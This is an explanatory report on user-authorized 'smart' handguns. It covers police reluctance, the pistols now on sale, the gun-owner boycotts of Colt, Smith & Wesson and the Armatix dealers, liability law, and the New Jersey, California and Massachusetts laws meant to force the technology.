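Supporters hoped police departments would be the first large customers, because departments buy many pistols at a time and civilians would have less reason to doubt a gun that officers trusted with their lives. In January 2016 President Obama instructed the Departments of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security to research the technology and explore its use in government agencies. Several police leaders, including the sheriff of King County in Washington State, the police chief of San Francisco and the president of the International Association of Chiefs of Police, said police should consider adopting the technology.

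Police departments did not follow. The King County sheriff, John Urquhart, had told a symposium in Seattle in 2015 that the technology was not ready for his officers, although he would be interested "if it worked 110 percent of the time". James Pasco, the executive director of the Fraternal Order of Police, a large police union, said that officers shouldn't have to be the guinea pigs for a gun that nobody had seen. Departments also had less to gain than in the 1980s, because attackers were killing far fewer officers with the officers' own guns. In 2016 the Justice Department published the specifications that a police pistol would have to meet, but it did not buy any pistols.

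The refusal then became an argument against selling the guns to anyone else. Larry Keane, the NSSF's general counsel, wrote in its *America's Love of Technology Meets Firearms in an Imperfect Union* (2013) that neither police nor soldiers were asking for the technology, and added, "Why should a civilian gun owner feel otherwise now?" But the technology could still suit a parent who keeps a gun in a bedroom, even if it doesn't suit a police officer.

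The Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association also advised against the guns for civilians in its *Written Testimony Regarding Personalized Firearms & Microstamping Technology* (2025), submitted to a state commission studying new gun technology. The chiefs worried about batteries, sensor errors and interference in a life-threatening moment, and doubted that the guns would suit households where several adults need access. They preferred safes with biometric locks, which they described as quick and affordable, and noted that state law already requires owners to store their guns securely. They supported further research but opposed any requirement to use the technology.

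The point about households is weaker than the others, because owners can usually enroll more than one person. The chiefs did not discuss whether their own officers should carry these guns.

In April 2026 Free State Firearms, a Kansas company, announced that the sheriff's office of Real County, Texas, which has fewer than 3,000 residents, was using the company's Sentry pistol when transporting prisoners. The pistol unlocks by radio when the user wears a ring. Prisoner transport suits such a gun better than most police work does, because the person most likely to grab it sits close to the officer and the trip is planned in advance. The public information about the pistol comes from its maker.

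### What is on sale

Maryland law requires the Handgun Roster Board to report every July on the market for these guns. The board's members include police officials, a representative of the National Rifle Association, a representative of a group that opposes gun violence, and Crifasi. It relies on public sources and does not commission tests.

The Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026) lists three pistols on sale in the United States, only one of which Maryland had approved:

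| Pistol | How it recognizes the user | Price | Where it is sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biofire Smart Gun | Fingerprint or face | From $1,499 | The company's website |
| LodeStar LNK9 | Fingerprint, PIN, Bluetooth | $994.99 | The company's website |
| Free State Firearms Sentry | Radio ring | $1,895 to $3,495 | A few partner dealers |

A year earlier the board had suspected that LodeStar was giving up. The company's new pistol is the cheapest of the three, but LodeStar recommends charging it every day. The owner can manually switch on a "deep sleep" mode that extends its battery life to five days.

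Biofire has the longest commercial record. It began taking orders in April 2023, when Verdict, a business news site, reported that deliveries could start by the end of that year. Dawn's *Smart gun operating on facial recognition goes on sale in US* (2023) reports that a prototype twice failed to fire in a demonstration for Reuters the week orders opened, and that the company blamed pre-production parts. Biofire shipped its first pistols in August 2024, according to Smoking Gun's *Biofire Ships First Smart Guns to Customers* (2024). Maryland approved the pistol that December, and by February 2025 people in all 50 states could buy it.

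The board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2025) explains that Maryland approved the pistol for meeting the state's ordinary criteria, without judging whether it was safer or better than any other. When members asked for independent tests of its reliability and its resistance to hacking, Biofire could not or would not provide them. Some members worried that owners might reprogram the electronic trigger to fire automatically. Others pointed out that police investigators could not test-fire a pistol that works only for authorized users, and that if the company could unlock it for them, someone else might be able to as well.

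Investors had put more than $38 million into Biofire by late 2024. That includes a $14 million round led by the venture capital firm Founders Fund, which Biometric Update reported in *Biometric smart gun maker raises $14 million and plans hiring spree*. Biofire would have to sell about 25,000 pistols at its lowest price to take in as much from customers.

None of the three makers has published sales figures, though Biofire had been shipping for more than two years by December 2026. A company with strong sales would have good reason to advertise them, but it might also want to keep them from competitors, so the lack of figures is only weak evidence of poor sales.

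Cohen cites a market-research firm that valued the global smart-gun market at $330.7 million in 2024. That would be about 220,000 pistols at Biofire's lowest price, yet Biofire shipped nothing until August of that year. The figure is hard to reconcile with the Maryland board's finding of very limited distribution and niche sales.

The board expects that to continue, partly because each pistol suits only a narrow use. It considers Biofire's and LodeStar's pistols suitable for home defense but not police duty, and thinks the Sentry could be carried but would not suit home defense. All three makers are small. Colt, Remington and FN once worked on such guns, but no major manufacturer has announced plans to sell one. The board says the reasons are "not objectively known".

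## Why gun makers and dealers held back

In the late 1990s, Colt and Smith & Wesson, two of the best-known American gun makers, both worked on pistols that would fire only for authorized users. Gun owners boycotted both companies before either had such a pistol to sell, and neither ever sold one.

In 1997, three years after investors bought Colt out of bankruptcy, the Justice Department gave the company $500,000 to develop its wristband pistol. New Jersey legislators were considering a bill to make such guns compulsory, so Colt seemed to many gun owners to be helping supporters of gun control. According to Parloff's (2015) *Fortune* article, *Smart guns: They're ready. Are we?*, a New Jersey affiliate of the National Rifle Association denounced the company and later called for a boycott. The group backed down, but one large dealer still lost a fifth of its Colt sales, or $1.5 million.

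Colt dropped the pistol in 2000, although the Justice Department had planned to buy 20 prototypes for police academies to test. Donald Zilkha, the investor who ran Colt, told Parloff that the pistol was expensive for a small company to develop and that the idea "met with limited enthusiasm from either side".

### The agreement with the Clinton administration

Smith & Wesson went much further than Colt because it was trying to get out of more than 30 lawsuits. In 1998 American cities began suing gun makers, much as states had sued tobacco companies, to recover the cost of treating gunshot victims. The cities also wanted safer designs, including guns that recognize their users. In December 1999 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) threatened to add a class action on behalf of the country's 3,200 public housing authorities.

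HUD's lawyers called five gun makers, according to Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history by the gun-control group Everytown. Only Ed Shultz, Smith & Wesson's chief executive, agreed to talk. He insisted on secrecy, and the two sides met at airports. Glock's general counsel joined them in February 2000 but left within weeks because he didn't share Shultz's belief that smart guns were feasible.

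The government announced the agreement on March 17, 2000. Smith & Wesson promised to spend 2 percent of its annual firearms revenue on technology that recognizes authorized users and to build the technology into all new designs within 36 months. Fifteen cities had agreed to drop the company from their suits.

These promises were weaker than they sound. The text, reproduced by Law Insider (2000), exempted existing designs, so the company could have kept selling its current pistols without the technology. The Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker*, from a group that favors gun control, called the deal a sham, partly because the company was already working on smart guns. At 2 percent of sales, a maker with $100 million in yearly sales would need 15 years to spend the $30 million that the National Academy of Engineering later estimated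 for developing such a gun.

The agreement asked more of dealers. As HUD's *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury* summarizes it, a shop that wanted to keep selling Smith & Wesson guns had to:

- sell guns only to people who had passed a safety course or exam;
- make a customer who bought several handguns wait 14 days for all but one of them;
- carry $1 million in liability insurance where it was available;
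- stop selling semiautomatic assault weapons and large-capacity magazines, whoever made them;
- open its records to an oversight commission.

The agreement also let police and soldiers opt out of the design rules if they certified a need. Kopel (2000), in *Smith & Wesson's Faustian Bargain, Part I*, objected that police would keep reliable guns while ordinary people had to use less effective ones.

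### The boycott

The NRA called the agreement a sellout and "an act of craven self-interest". The NSSF said the company had violated the trust of its customers and the whole industry. Gun Tests' *Boycott Smith & Wesson?* reported that the lobbying group Gun Owners of America called for a boycott of "Clinton & Wesson" four days after the announcement. The magazine's editor received nearly 100 messages about the deal, all hostile.

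Some dealers objected mainly to the sales rules. A spokesman for RSR Group, Smith & Wesson's biggest customer, complained that Smith & Wesson had "agreed to something we can't adhere to", according to Reason's *Gun Dealers* (2000). The smart-gun clause was only one of dozens in the agreement, so the boycott is poor evidence of how gun owners would have treated a company that sold a smart gun without such an agreement.

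Smith & Wesson's sales fell by nearly 40 percent within a year. It shut two factories for a time and laid off 125 of the 725 workers at its main plant in Springfield, Massachusetts. Shultz had lost his job by September. In May 2001 the company's British owner, Tomkins, which had paid $112 million for it in 1987, sold it for $15 million to a buyer that also took on its debts.

The boycott probably wasn't responsible for all of this. ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* reported that gun sales were falling generally, and a former industry lobbyist said that buyers felt less urgency once they no longer expected new restrictions from Washington. But other gun makers could see what had happened to the one company that signed.

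Shultz was sure other gun makers would follow him, according to Bearing Arms' *Former Smith & Wesson CEO* (2021). The Clinton White House (2000) also hoped that they would "step forward too". Glock spent a few days considering whether to sign, then refused. Andrew Cuomo, who ran HUD, later wrote that the other makers decided to wait for the November election because they expected George W. Bush to give them immunity from the lawsuits if he won. Bush won, and his administration never enforced the agreement. Smith & Wesson kept working quietly on smart guns until 2005, with $3.7 million in federal grants, according to Smoking Gun's *The Rise of Smart Guns*.

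Officials tried to make up for Smith & Wesson's losses by steering police purchases toward makers that signed. Hausman reported in *Small Arms Review* that the NSSF responded by suing Cuomo, two state attorneys general and officials of 14 cities for conspiring to restrain trade. Meanwhile, six attorneys general were investigating whether the industry had conspired against Smith & Wesson.

The Federal Trade Commission investigated the same allegation for three years and closed the case in August 2003, as IndustryWeek's *U.S. Regulators Call Off Antitrust Probe Of Gun Industry* reported. It found too little evidence of collusion but did not rule it out. Customers and dealers who were angry for their own reasons could have done the same damage without colluding.

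New Jersey didn't pass its smart-gun law until 2002, after the boycott of Smith & Wesson and after Colt had given up, so the boycotts can't have been a response to a mandate already in force. Two law-review articles, *Technologies of Violence* and Stevenson's *Smart Guns, the Law, and the Second Amendment* (2020), get this order wrong and present the Smith & Wesson boycott as a reaction to the law. The bill had been public since 1997, however, and may have made gun owners more suspicious.

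### The dealers who offered the Armatix iP1

New Jersey's law was in force by 2014, when the German company Armatix tried to sell its iP1 pistol in the United States. Gun owners feared that a sale anywhere in the country would start the countdown to the state's ban on ordinary handguns.

The pistol's designer, Ernst Mauch, had spent most of his career at the gun maker Heckler & Koch. In 2000 he had to testify in a lawsuit over a teenager who had accidentally killed a friend with his father's pistol. Mauch remembers saying that the gun could not identify who was holding it, and then wondering whether a gun could be made to do so. He hoped the iP1 would appeal to young parents who wanted protection but were afraid to keep a gun near their children.

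Belinda Padilla, who ran Armatix's American operations, found a dealer near Los Angeles, the Oak Tree Gun Club. She told Parloff that scores of people lined up to try the pistol there in November 2013, and that nearly all of them asked to be told when it went on sale. On February 17, 2014, the *Washington Post* quoted the club's owner, James Mitchell, saying that the iP1 could "revolutionize the gun industry". Within about three days, the club had taken down Armatix's signs and painted over its shooting range. Mitchell said the club had never sold the gun. The *Post*'s reporter responded with a photograph that seemed to show it on sale.

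Gun owners had been posting angrily about the club on a California gun forum. The NRA denied that any of its senior national officers had contacted Mitchell, though its spokesman said he could not speak for its more than five million members.

Padilla then turned to Andy Raymond, the co-owner of Engage Armament in Rockville, Maryland, whose shop was full of assault-style rifles. Raymond thought the iP1 would bring new people to gun ownership. When word of his plan to sell it got out on May 1, 2014, he received many death threats, and one caller threatened to burn down the shop. Raymond spent the night there and recorded a video saying he would not sell the pistol. Padilla received death threats too.

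A gun dealer in Nebraska began selling the iP1 to other dealers over the internet in January 2015, but he asked Parloff not to print his surname. Mauch left Armatix that April, and the company filed for bankruptcy the same year.

It is unclear how well the pistol would have sold if dealers had stocked it. It cost $1,798 when many handguns sold for about $600, and it fired small .22 ammunition, which few people choose for self-defense. Its vulnerability to cheap magnets became public only in 2017, so that flaw can't explain the maker's bankruptcy.

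### How a safer gun could lead to lawsuits

Gun makers also worried about being sued. *Owner-Authorized Handguns*, the National Academies' 2003 summary of a workshop, includes a clear account of the law by David Fischer, a law professor at the University of Missouri.

A company is liable for an injury caused by its dangerous product only if the product is defective. In most states, courts decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risk against the burden of removing that risk. Capping every car's speed at 20 miles an hour would save many lives, but the law doesn't require it, because the cars would be much less useful. The injured person therefore has to show that the company could have used a design that was safer overall, at a reasonable cost.

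For guns, the worry goes like this:

1. As long as nobody sells a reliable user-authorized gun, the maker of an ordinary pistol can say that no safer design is available.
2. One company begins to sell a user-authorized gun that works. Anyone can now see that the design is possible and how much it costs.
3. A child kills a friend with one of the same company's ordinary pistols. The family's lawyer argues that the company knew how to prevent the death and left out the lock anyway.
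4. Lawyers make the same argument against other gun makers, because the law expects manufacturers to keep up with the state of the art.

The lawyer Arthur Bryant told the workshop that something similar had happened to Ford. A boy wearing only a lap belt in the back seat suffered brain damage in a crash, and his lawyers could point out that Ford already sold cars with rear shoulder belts in Europe. The jury awarded millions of dollars.

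Fischer was less worried than the industry about step 3. He compared a company that makes 20 ordinary models and one smart gun to a car maker that sells cars with and without antilock brakes and is not liable for leaving them out. He thought this could change if the technology became very good and buyers came to expect it. A new smart gun also would not make older guns defective, because courts judge a product by what was possible when the company made it. In a 1989 case, a 13-year-old had shot himself while twirling a replica of a 19th-century revolver, and the jury found for Colt even though a modern safety would have prevented the accident.

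The NSSF's Larry Keane also told the workshop that the absence of a smart device would not make a gun defective. He has since warned that lawyers would argue it did. Both can be true, because a company can win a lawsuit and still have to pay for its defense. Suppose a maker sells 200,000 ordinary pistols a year and earns $200 on each of 5,000 smart guns, for a profit of $1 million. If selling the smart gun raises the company's expected legal costs by $5 per ordinary pistol, the added costs equal that profit.

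The company could also face lawsuits over the smart gun itself. If a dead battery leaves the gun locked, an owner who could not defend herself may sue, and if it leaves the gun unlocked, the parents of a child who fired it may sue. The company faces the same problem when it sets the range of a radio ring. Whatever it chooses, a lawyer can argue that the other choice would have been safer. Fischer's advice was to build the best lock possible, write good warnings, buy insurance and add its cost to the price.

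### What the 2005 immunity law changed

In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over the criminal or unlawful misuse of their products. It has an exception for harm that results directly from a defect in design or manufacture. How much it protects a company depends on the kind of case:

| What happened | Can the victim sue the maker? |
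|---|---|
| A thief shoots someone with a stolen ordinary pistol | Generally not |
| A child accidentally shoots a friend with an ordinary pistol | Disputed |
| A smart gun fails to fire for its owner, or fires for a child, because its lock is defective | Probably |

Stevenson cites the law professor Stephen Sugarman, who thinks the exception covers children's accidents. But after a 13-year-old shot a friend with his father's pistol, the friend's family sued Beretta, and the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the act barred the suit. *Technologies of Violence* reports that courts generally don't accept a missing safety feature as a design defect.

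The act therefore gives more protection to a company that sells only ordinary guns than to one that adds a lock. It also greatly weakens the argument, at least in the United States, that selling one smart gun would expose every ordinary gun to lawsuits. If fear of such lawsuits had been the main obstacle, large makers should have become more interested in smart guns after 2005, but they did not.

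The act also removed a reason to build safer guns. Lawsuits had led Smith & Wesson to negotiate in 2000, and one had started Mauch thinking about smart guns. Dennis Henigan, a lawyer for the Brady Center, a gun-control group, told the workshop that no American company had sold a gun with a built-in lock before his group filed the first suit over the lack of one in 1995. By the time of the workshop, at least seven did, although only one state required it. Bryant thought the threat of lawsuits could both encourage companies to make safer products and discourage them from being the first to sell an unproven design.

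The American act doesn't apply in Canada, where Smith & Wesson is now defending the kind of suit the industry feared. In July 2018 a gunman with a stolen Smith & Wesson pistol killed two people and injured 13 on Danforth Avenue in Toronto. The victims and their families argue that the company was negligent to sell the pistol without authorized-user technology, according to Bennett Jones' *Court of Appeal Certifies Negligence Claim Against Gun Manufacturer for Mass Shooting*. AmmoLand's *Smith & Wesson's Clinton-Era Agreement Resurrected in Canadian Lawsuit*, which reprints an NRA article, reports that their evidence includes at least seven of the company's patent applications, the first from 1998, and the promise it made in 2000.

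Ontario's highest court let the class action proceed in 2025. In June 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to review that decision, as CP24's *Class-action lawsuit over deadly Toronto shooting clears another legal hurdle* (2026) reported. No court has yet decided whether the pistol's design was negligent. But Smith & Wesson's research on smart guns has given the plaintiffs something to use against it, even though the company never sold one. A cautious company might conclude that it is safer not to research smart guns at all.

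### The industry's case and its critics

The NSSF says the industry opposes laws that would make smart guns compulsory, not the technology itself. It argues that the technology is immature and that many owners neither need nor want it, and it supports federal grants for further research. Keane told the National Academies workshop that gun makers had come there to describe their own smart-gun work, which did not suggest that they were suppressing it.

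Parloff adds a financial reason for the industry's caution. In 2015 the whole industry sold about $8 billion worth of guns, at low profit margins. Companies whose most popular pistols derived from a 1911 design would have had to learn electronics.

Critics reply that the large companies could have afforded to try. When Parloff wrote, Smith & Wesson's most recent annual net sales were $627 million. The National Academy of Engineering estimated that a smart gun would cost $30 million over 5 to 10 years, or about 0.5 to 1 percent of those sales each year. Henigan said that gun makers had found money to research fitting more firepower into smaller guns but had not taken misuse by unauthorized people seriously.

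In 2018 shareholders of Ruger and Smith & Wesson voted to make the companies report on their efforts to develop safer guns. Both companies answered that the technology was unreliable and that there was no real market for it. Smoking Gun argues that a company with a research budget of millions of dollars should ask what it could build rather than what already exists.

The critics have a good case that the companies chose not to try, but the companies may also have been right that a smart gun would lose money. Whether the industry opposes only mandates is harder to judge. Smith & Wesson signed under threat of lawsuits, so the NSSF could attack that deal without opposing smart guns as such. But gun owners also threatened to kill Raymond, a shop owner who wanted to offer his customers one more choice.

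### Why investors stayed away

With the large makers out, the work fell to start-ups, which needed outside money. Many investors avoid gun companies, as they do tobacco companies. Institutions with policies restricting investment in weapons managed $74 billion in 2012 and more than $1.5 trillion by 2018. Donors who supported gun control were also reluctant, because they would still be funding a gun.

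Venture capitalists also tend to prefer software, which costs little to copy once it works. A gun company has to build a prototype, test it, redesign it and then set up a factory. Investors in such a company often hope to sell it to a larger one, but the established gun makers weren't buying smart-gun start-ups. *Technologies of Violence* quotes a venture capitalist who called the technology "uninvestable" and said it would take "multiple miracles" to bring a product to market. Biofire nonetheless raised more than $38 million from investors.

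### The cost of going first

Colt, Smith & Wesson and Armatix's dealers each adopted, or promised to adopt, a safety feature that their competitors lacked. A first mover like this pays to develop the feature and takes the blame from customers who dislike it. Much of the benefit goes to people who don't buy the gun, such as a neighbor's child or the victim of a robbery. Competitors can pick up the customers it loses and later learn from its mistakes.

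Suppose two gun makers each earn $10 million a year. Adding a lock costs $1 million, and if only one company adds it, angry customers switch to the other, shifting $4 million in profit. The company with the lock then earns $5 million and its rival $14 million. If both add it, customers have nowhere else to go and each company earns $9 million. Whatever its rival does, each company earns more without the lock, so neither adds it, even if the locks would prevent far more than $2 million in harm.

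The 2000 agreement was meant to deal with this by requiring Smith & Wesson to put the technology in all its guns, including existing designs, only if the eight largest sellers agreed to do the same. But the agreement gave the others little reason to sign while they could gain customers by staying out. Even if all eight had signed, buyers could still have turned to smaller makers or to the millions of ordinary guns already in circulation.

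A company can also profit from going first. Fischer expected that a company with patents on a very good smart gun would have a huge advantage, especially if courts began to treat ordinary guns as defective. The inventor Steve Gass built a successful company, SawStop, on a patented table saw that detects contact with a finger. People pay extra for Gass's saw because it usually protects their own fingers. The buyer of a smart gun pays extra mostly to protect other people, and she is the one in danger if the gun fails to unlock.

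## Laws that tried to force the technology

A law can remove the disadvantage of being the first gun maker to add a lock by requiring all of them to add one at the same time. A technology-forcing law goes further and requires something that existing products can't yet do, so companies have to invent it. New Jersey passed a similar law for handguns in 2002, but by 2014 one of its authors was offering to repeal it.

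### New Jersey's 2002 law

New Jersey legislators wrote in the opening findings of *Chapter 130*, the state's Childproof Handgun Law, that they wanted to foster the development of "personalized handguns". They noted that the state had already set aside $1 million for the technology, a fifth of what the federal government allocated that year.

The law laid out a sequence:

1. Every six months, the state attorney general had to report whether personalized handguns were available.
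2. They counted as available once a manufacturer had delivered at least one production model to a licensed dealer or wholesaler "in New Jersey or any other state". Prototypes did not count.
3. Two years after reporting that the guns were available, the attorney general had to tell the State Police to draw up a list of approved models, which they had to finish within six months.
4. About six months after the list came out, dealers could no longer sell any handgun that was not personalized, except antiques.

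The whole countdown would have taken 30 to 36 months, depending on how quickly the State Police finished the list, so some accounts of the law give two and a half years and others three.

A handgun counted as personalized only if it fired solely for "an authorized or recognized user". The maker had to build in the technology during manufacture, so a conversion kit like the Magna-Trigger would not have qualified, and the technology had to be hard for the owner to switch off. The attorney general also had to find the gun as reliable as the maker's ordinary handguns. If the maker had no reliability standard, the usual industry standard applied. The law set no limit on how often a lock could wrongly block its owner.

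The ban would have applied only to businesses that made or sold handguns. New Jersey residents could have kept the handguns they had, and dealers could have kept selling ordinary rifles and shotguns. A dealer who knowingly broke the ban would have committed a crime.

Legislators exempted the military, federal officers, and handguns for certain shooting competitions, such as Olympic events. They also exempted state and local police, at least at first. Within 30 days of the list's publication, the state had to set up a seven-member commission to decide whether the listed guns were suitable for police work. If the commission decided they were, the attorney general could extend the ban to police purchases.

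The commission would have consisted of a prosecutor, a firearms instructor, a sheriff, the head of the State Police, and three other officers, two of them from police unions. Police would have had a large say in when the rule applied to them. Civilian buyers had no such body, and the ban on selling them ordinary handguns would have taken effect whether or not the commission had reached a decision.

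### How one sale could start the countdown

Under the law's trigger clause, the first delivery to a dealer in any state, even of a single gun, would bring the requirement into force, regardless of price, the number of models on offer or public demand.

If New Jersey's law had still been in force when Biofire shipped its first pistols in August 2024, sales in other states could have helped restrict what New Jersey shops could sell. Federal law generally requires a handgun sold across state lines to go through a licensed dealer, so even a pistol bought on the company's website would have been delivered to one. If the attorney general had found in November 2024 that the pistol qualified, New Jersey's ban would have started between May and November 2027.

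This gave gun owners across the country a reason to stop the first sale. Stopping it was fairly easy, because in early 2014 only one company and one or two shops were trying to make it. If the ban had instead depended on three manufacturers each selling 10,000 guns, scaring off one shop in Maryland would have achieved very little, and the first few thousand buyers would not have affected anyone else.

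The law did offer a reward to a company that went first. If New Jersey dealers sold, say, 50,000 handguns a year and the only approved model cost $1,500, its maker could take in up to $75 million a year. But the company would first have to survive about three years of gun owners blaming it for the coming ban. Armatix went bankrupt the year after its two dealers backed out.

New Jersey's law gave established gun makers a reason not to sell user-authorized handguns, because they could keep selling ordinary ones there as long as nobody sold the new kind. Loretta Weinberg, the state senator who wrote the law with her colleague Richard Codey, compared it to laws requiring seat belts and airbags, according to The Trace (2023). But car makers could not delay a seat-belt rule by agreeing not to install seat belts, whereas New Jersey's law would have required companies to use the technology only after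 someone chose to develop it.

### The ruling on the iP1

On May 2, 2014, the day after news got out that a Maryland shop planned to sell the iP1, Weinberg offered to repeal the law if the National Rifle Association agreed not to stand in the way of the technology. The offer did not lead to a repeal.

A local chapter of the Brady Center, a gun-control group, sued that month to make the attorney general issue the report the law required, Courthouse News reported. The plaintiffs said the state had not filed the reports for about ten years. Kopel pointed out that the report they wanted, one declaring the guns available, would start the countdown to the ban. Gun owners therefore had reason to fear that the iP1 would end ordinary handgun sales in New Jersey.

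In November, the New Jersey Attorney General's office concluded that the iP1 was not a personalized handgun, because anyone holding it within 10 inches of the watch could fire it (*Attorney General’s Report to the Governor and the Legislature*, 2014). Selling it would therefore not start the countdown. Because this settled the matter, the office did not examine whether the pistol was reliable.

The office read the law strictly. It acknowledged that the law named radio tags among the technologies a personalized handgun could use, but it also considered that an attacker might take the watch by force. An attacker could take a ring too, so the same reasoning might well have excluded most guns unlocked by an object rather than by the user's body.

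If the office was right, the Maryland shop could have sold the iP1 without any effect on New Jersey. Neither the shop's owner nor the people threatening him could have known this in May. The trigger clause was precise about deliveries, but nobody could tell whether a particular gun qualified until the attorney general decided.

### The 2019 replacement

Weinberg and Codey next proposed to drop the ban and make dealers stock user-authorized guns alongside ordinary ones. The NRA opposed this too, testifying that the bill replaced "one bad mandate with another" and asking for full repeal, according to NRA-ILA's *New Jersey* (2016). The New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S3249* shows that an Assembly committee approved the bill 6–3 on January 7, 2016, but the governor let it die unsigned.

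A new governor, Phil Murphy, signed a similar bill in July 2019. The New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101* (2019) repealed the ban and created the Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission, which sets standards and keeps a roster of approved models. Within 60 days of the first approval, every licensed gun shop must:

- offer at least one approved model for sale and display it where customers can easily see it;
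- post the roster and a sign explaining what these guns do that ordinary ones don't;
- take orders for any model on the roster;
- reorder within 21 days if it sells out.

A shop that does not comply can be fined up to $500 the first time and $1,000 the second, and can lose its license for six months after that. An earlier draft would have let small shops apply for an exemption, but legislators removed that provision.

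The 2019 law also relaxed the definition from a gun that fires only for authorized users to one that is "reasonably resistant" to being fired by anyone else. The new standards refer to devices or objects that the user may need in order to fire the gun. A pistol that works with a ring or watch therefore has a better chance of qualifying than it had under the 2014 ruling.

Approval has moved slowly. The Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission began meeting only in 2022 and adopted its *Performance Standards and Qualifying Criteria Resolution* (2023) in June 2023, nearly four years after the law passed. At that point it still had to design the tests and an application process, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns* (2023). In April 2025 the office's *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission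 (PHAC)* page still described the commission as creating a process for getting a gun onto the roster.

No approval seems to have become public since then. Giffords, a gun-control group, still listed the dealers' duties as current law in August 2026, but those duties apply only once a model is on the roster. New Jersey shops are therefore probably not yet required to stock any guns that fire only for authorized users.

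One reason may be that companies don't want to apply. Kai Kloepfer, Biofire's chief executive, told The Trace in 2023 that the company would not submit its pistol, because forcing shops to stock it would turn them against the technology. The refusal cost Biofire little. The state has more than 300 gun shops, and if each had bought one pistol at $1,499, Biofire would have taken in about $450,000. The company was also years away from filling wholesale orders at the time.

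The law allows a "manufacturer or other entity" to apply, so an advocacy group might be able to submit Biofire's pistol without the company's consent and pay for the tests. The attorney general's office would not tell The Trace whether the commission could add a gun without an application. If the commission can't, the 2019 law has a milder version of the old problem, because one applicant's decision still triggers the obligation on every shop in the state. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the shops therefore has a reason not to apply.

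Margot Hirsch, who runs a foundation that funds safer gun technology, also opposes the new law. She told The Trace that the commission was setting standards without true experts, although its members include the inventor of a biometric gun lock.

### Other ways to push

California has tried to force gun makers to adopt a different technology, microstamping, in which a pistol marks each cartridge case it fires with a tiny code. Police who find the case can then identify the gun. Like a lock that recognizes its user, microstamping costs the maker money and mostly benefits other people.

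California passed its first microstamping law in 2007. It applied only to new handgun models, and lawsuits by gun makers and gun-rights groups delayed it, according to Massachusetts's Special Legislative Commission on Emerging Firearm Technology (2025). A second California law, passed in 2023, will bar dealers from selling semiautomatic pistols without microstamping from January 2028. The state's Department of Justice must first determine that the technology is viable, which it did in July 2025, and that pistols or parts with it are available.

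Three differences make the 2023 law harder to block than New Jersey's 2002 law. The state can pay companies to make the parts instead of waiting for a gun maker to volunteer. A dealer or gunsmith can fit the part to a pistol that doesn't have it, so a maker can't keep the law from taking effect just by leaving the part out. And the state has to determine by July 2027 whether the parts are available at commercially reasonable prices, whereas the 2002 law ignored price. Opponents can still sue, and one lawsuit was under way when the Massachusetts commission reported.

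New Jersey passed its own microstamping law in 2022. It also requires shops to stock an approved model once one exists, but it adds a rebate of up to $30 for buyers and a fund to help police departments buy the guns.

The Obama administration could require little of gun makers without Congress. Its Justice Department published Greene's review and the police specifications, and held a gun safety technology challenge in 2015. WHYY's *NJ lawmaker applauds Obama endorsement of ‘smart gun’ technology* reported that Weinberg welcomed Obama's 2016 order to explore the technology. But the government never promised to buy a pistol that met its specifications. An order for 20,000 pistols at $1,500 each, payable only if they passed the tests, would have been worth $30 million, about what the National Academy of Engineering thought it would cost to develop one. It would also have paid the company that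 went first, without taking any gun away from civilians.

The Special Legislative Commission on Emerging Firearm Technology discussed a mandate for user-authorized guns in Massachusetts but decided against recommending one. Kloepfer told its members that Biofire was the only American company making such guns and that its pistol cost four times as much to make as an ordinary one. He also said a mandate would be hard to enforce while the industry was so young and Biofire objected.

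The commission instead recommended exempting the guns from sales tax for five years and studying whether people bought more of them. Members voted 10–2 for the plain exemption, with one abstaining, but only 7–5 for a version that required the buyer to trade in an ordinary gun. The three members who voted against a microstamping mandate, which the commission recommended 9–3, supported the exemption only without the trade-in requirement. They also voted against the final report.

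The tax break would be small, however. The Massachusetts sales tax is 6.25 percent, so a buyer would save about $94 on Biofire's $1,499 pistol, which costs at least $700 more than a typical handgun.

| Law or proposal | What brings it into force | What happens to ordinary handguns |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, 2002 (repealed) | One production model reaches a dealer in any state | Dealers must stop selling them within about three years |
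| New Jersey, 2019 | A state commission approves a first model | They stay on sale next to an approved model |
| California, 2023 (microstamping) | The state finds the technology viable and available; 2028 at the earliest | Dealers may sell a semiautomatic pistol only if it has the feature |
| Massachusetts, 2025 (proposed) | The legislature passes the tax break | They stay on sale |

### Did the mandate kill the market?

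People on both sides of the gun debate agree that New Jersey's 2002 law backfired. Weinberg spent years trying to change it. Murphy said it had led the gun lobby to suppress the technology, according to TheBlaze, a conservative news site. The NRA's magazine, America's 1st Freedom, said in *NJ Lawmaker Who Killed The Market For Smart Guns Wants Credit* (2016) that the law had driven away makers and sellers. Biofire raised the point unprompted with Maryland's Handgun Roster Board.

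This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each of them could benefit from the claim. Murphy could use it to blame the gun lobby, and the NRA could use it to oppose any new mandate. So could the NSSF, which told GunsAmerica in 2015 that it opposed even a rule requiring shops to stock the guns. Biofire sells to gun owners, many of whom dislike mandates.

The best evidence that the New Jersey law did harm comes from 2014, when people in California and Maryland went to great lengths to stop two shops from selling an expensive .22 pistol. Their effort would make little sense if they had merely disliked the product, but under the law a sale in another state might take choices away from people in New Jersey. That also made it hard for a shop owner to argue that he was only offering customers one more choice.

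New Jersey's law can't explain what happened before it passed. By the end of 2000, Sandia had found no acceptable technology for police, Colt had given up, and gun owners had boycotted Smith & Wesson. The New Jersey bill was public by then, but gun owners had plenty of other reasons to be angry with the company.

The law did not stop development right away either. Smith & Wesson and FN kept working on the technology for several years, and Greene still found three advanced designs in 2013. The law therefore seems to have discouraged companies from selling user-authorized guns more than from inventing them, though the fear of trouble over sales may also have kept some companies and investors from starting.

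The Maryland Handgun Roster Board noted that it had almost nothing to report for years, until about the time New Jersey repealed its ban, and took this as support for Biofire's view. But fingerprint readers and face recognition also became much cheaper and better in the same period, because phone makers were putting them into their products. Either the repeal or the improved technology could explain the timing.

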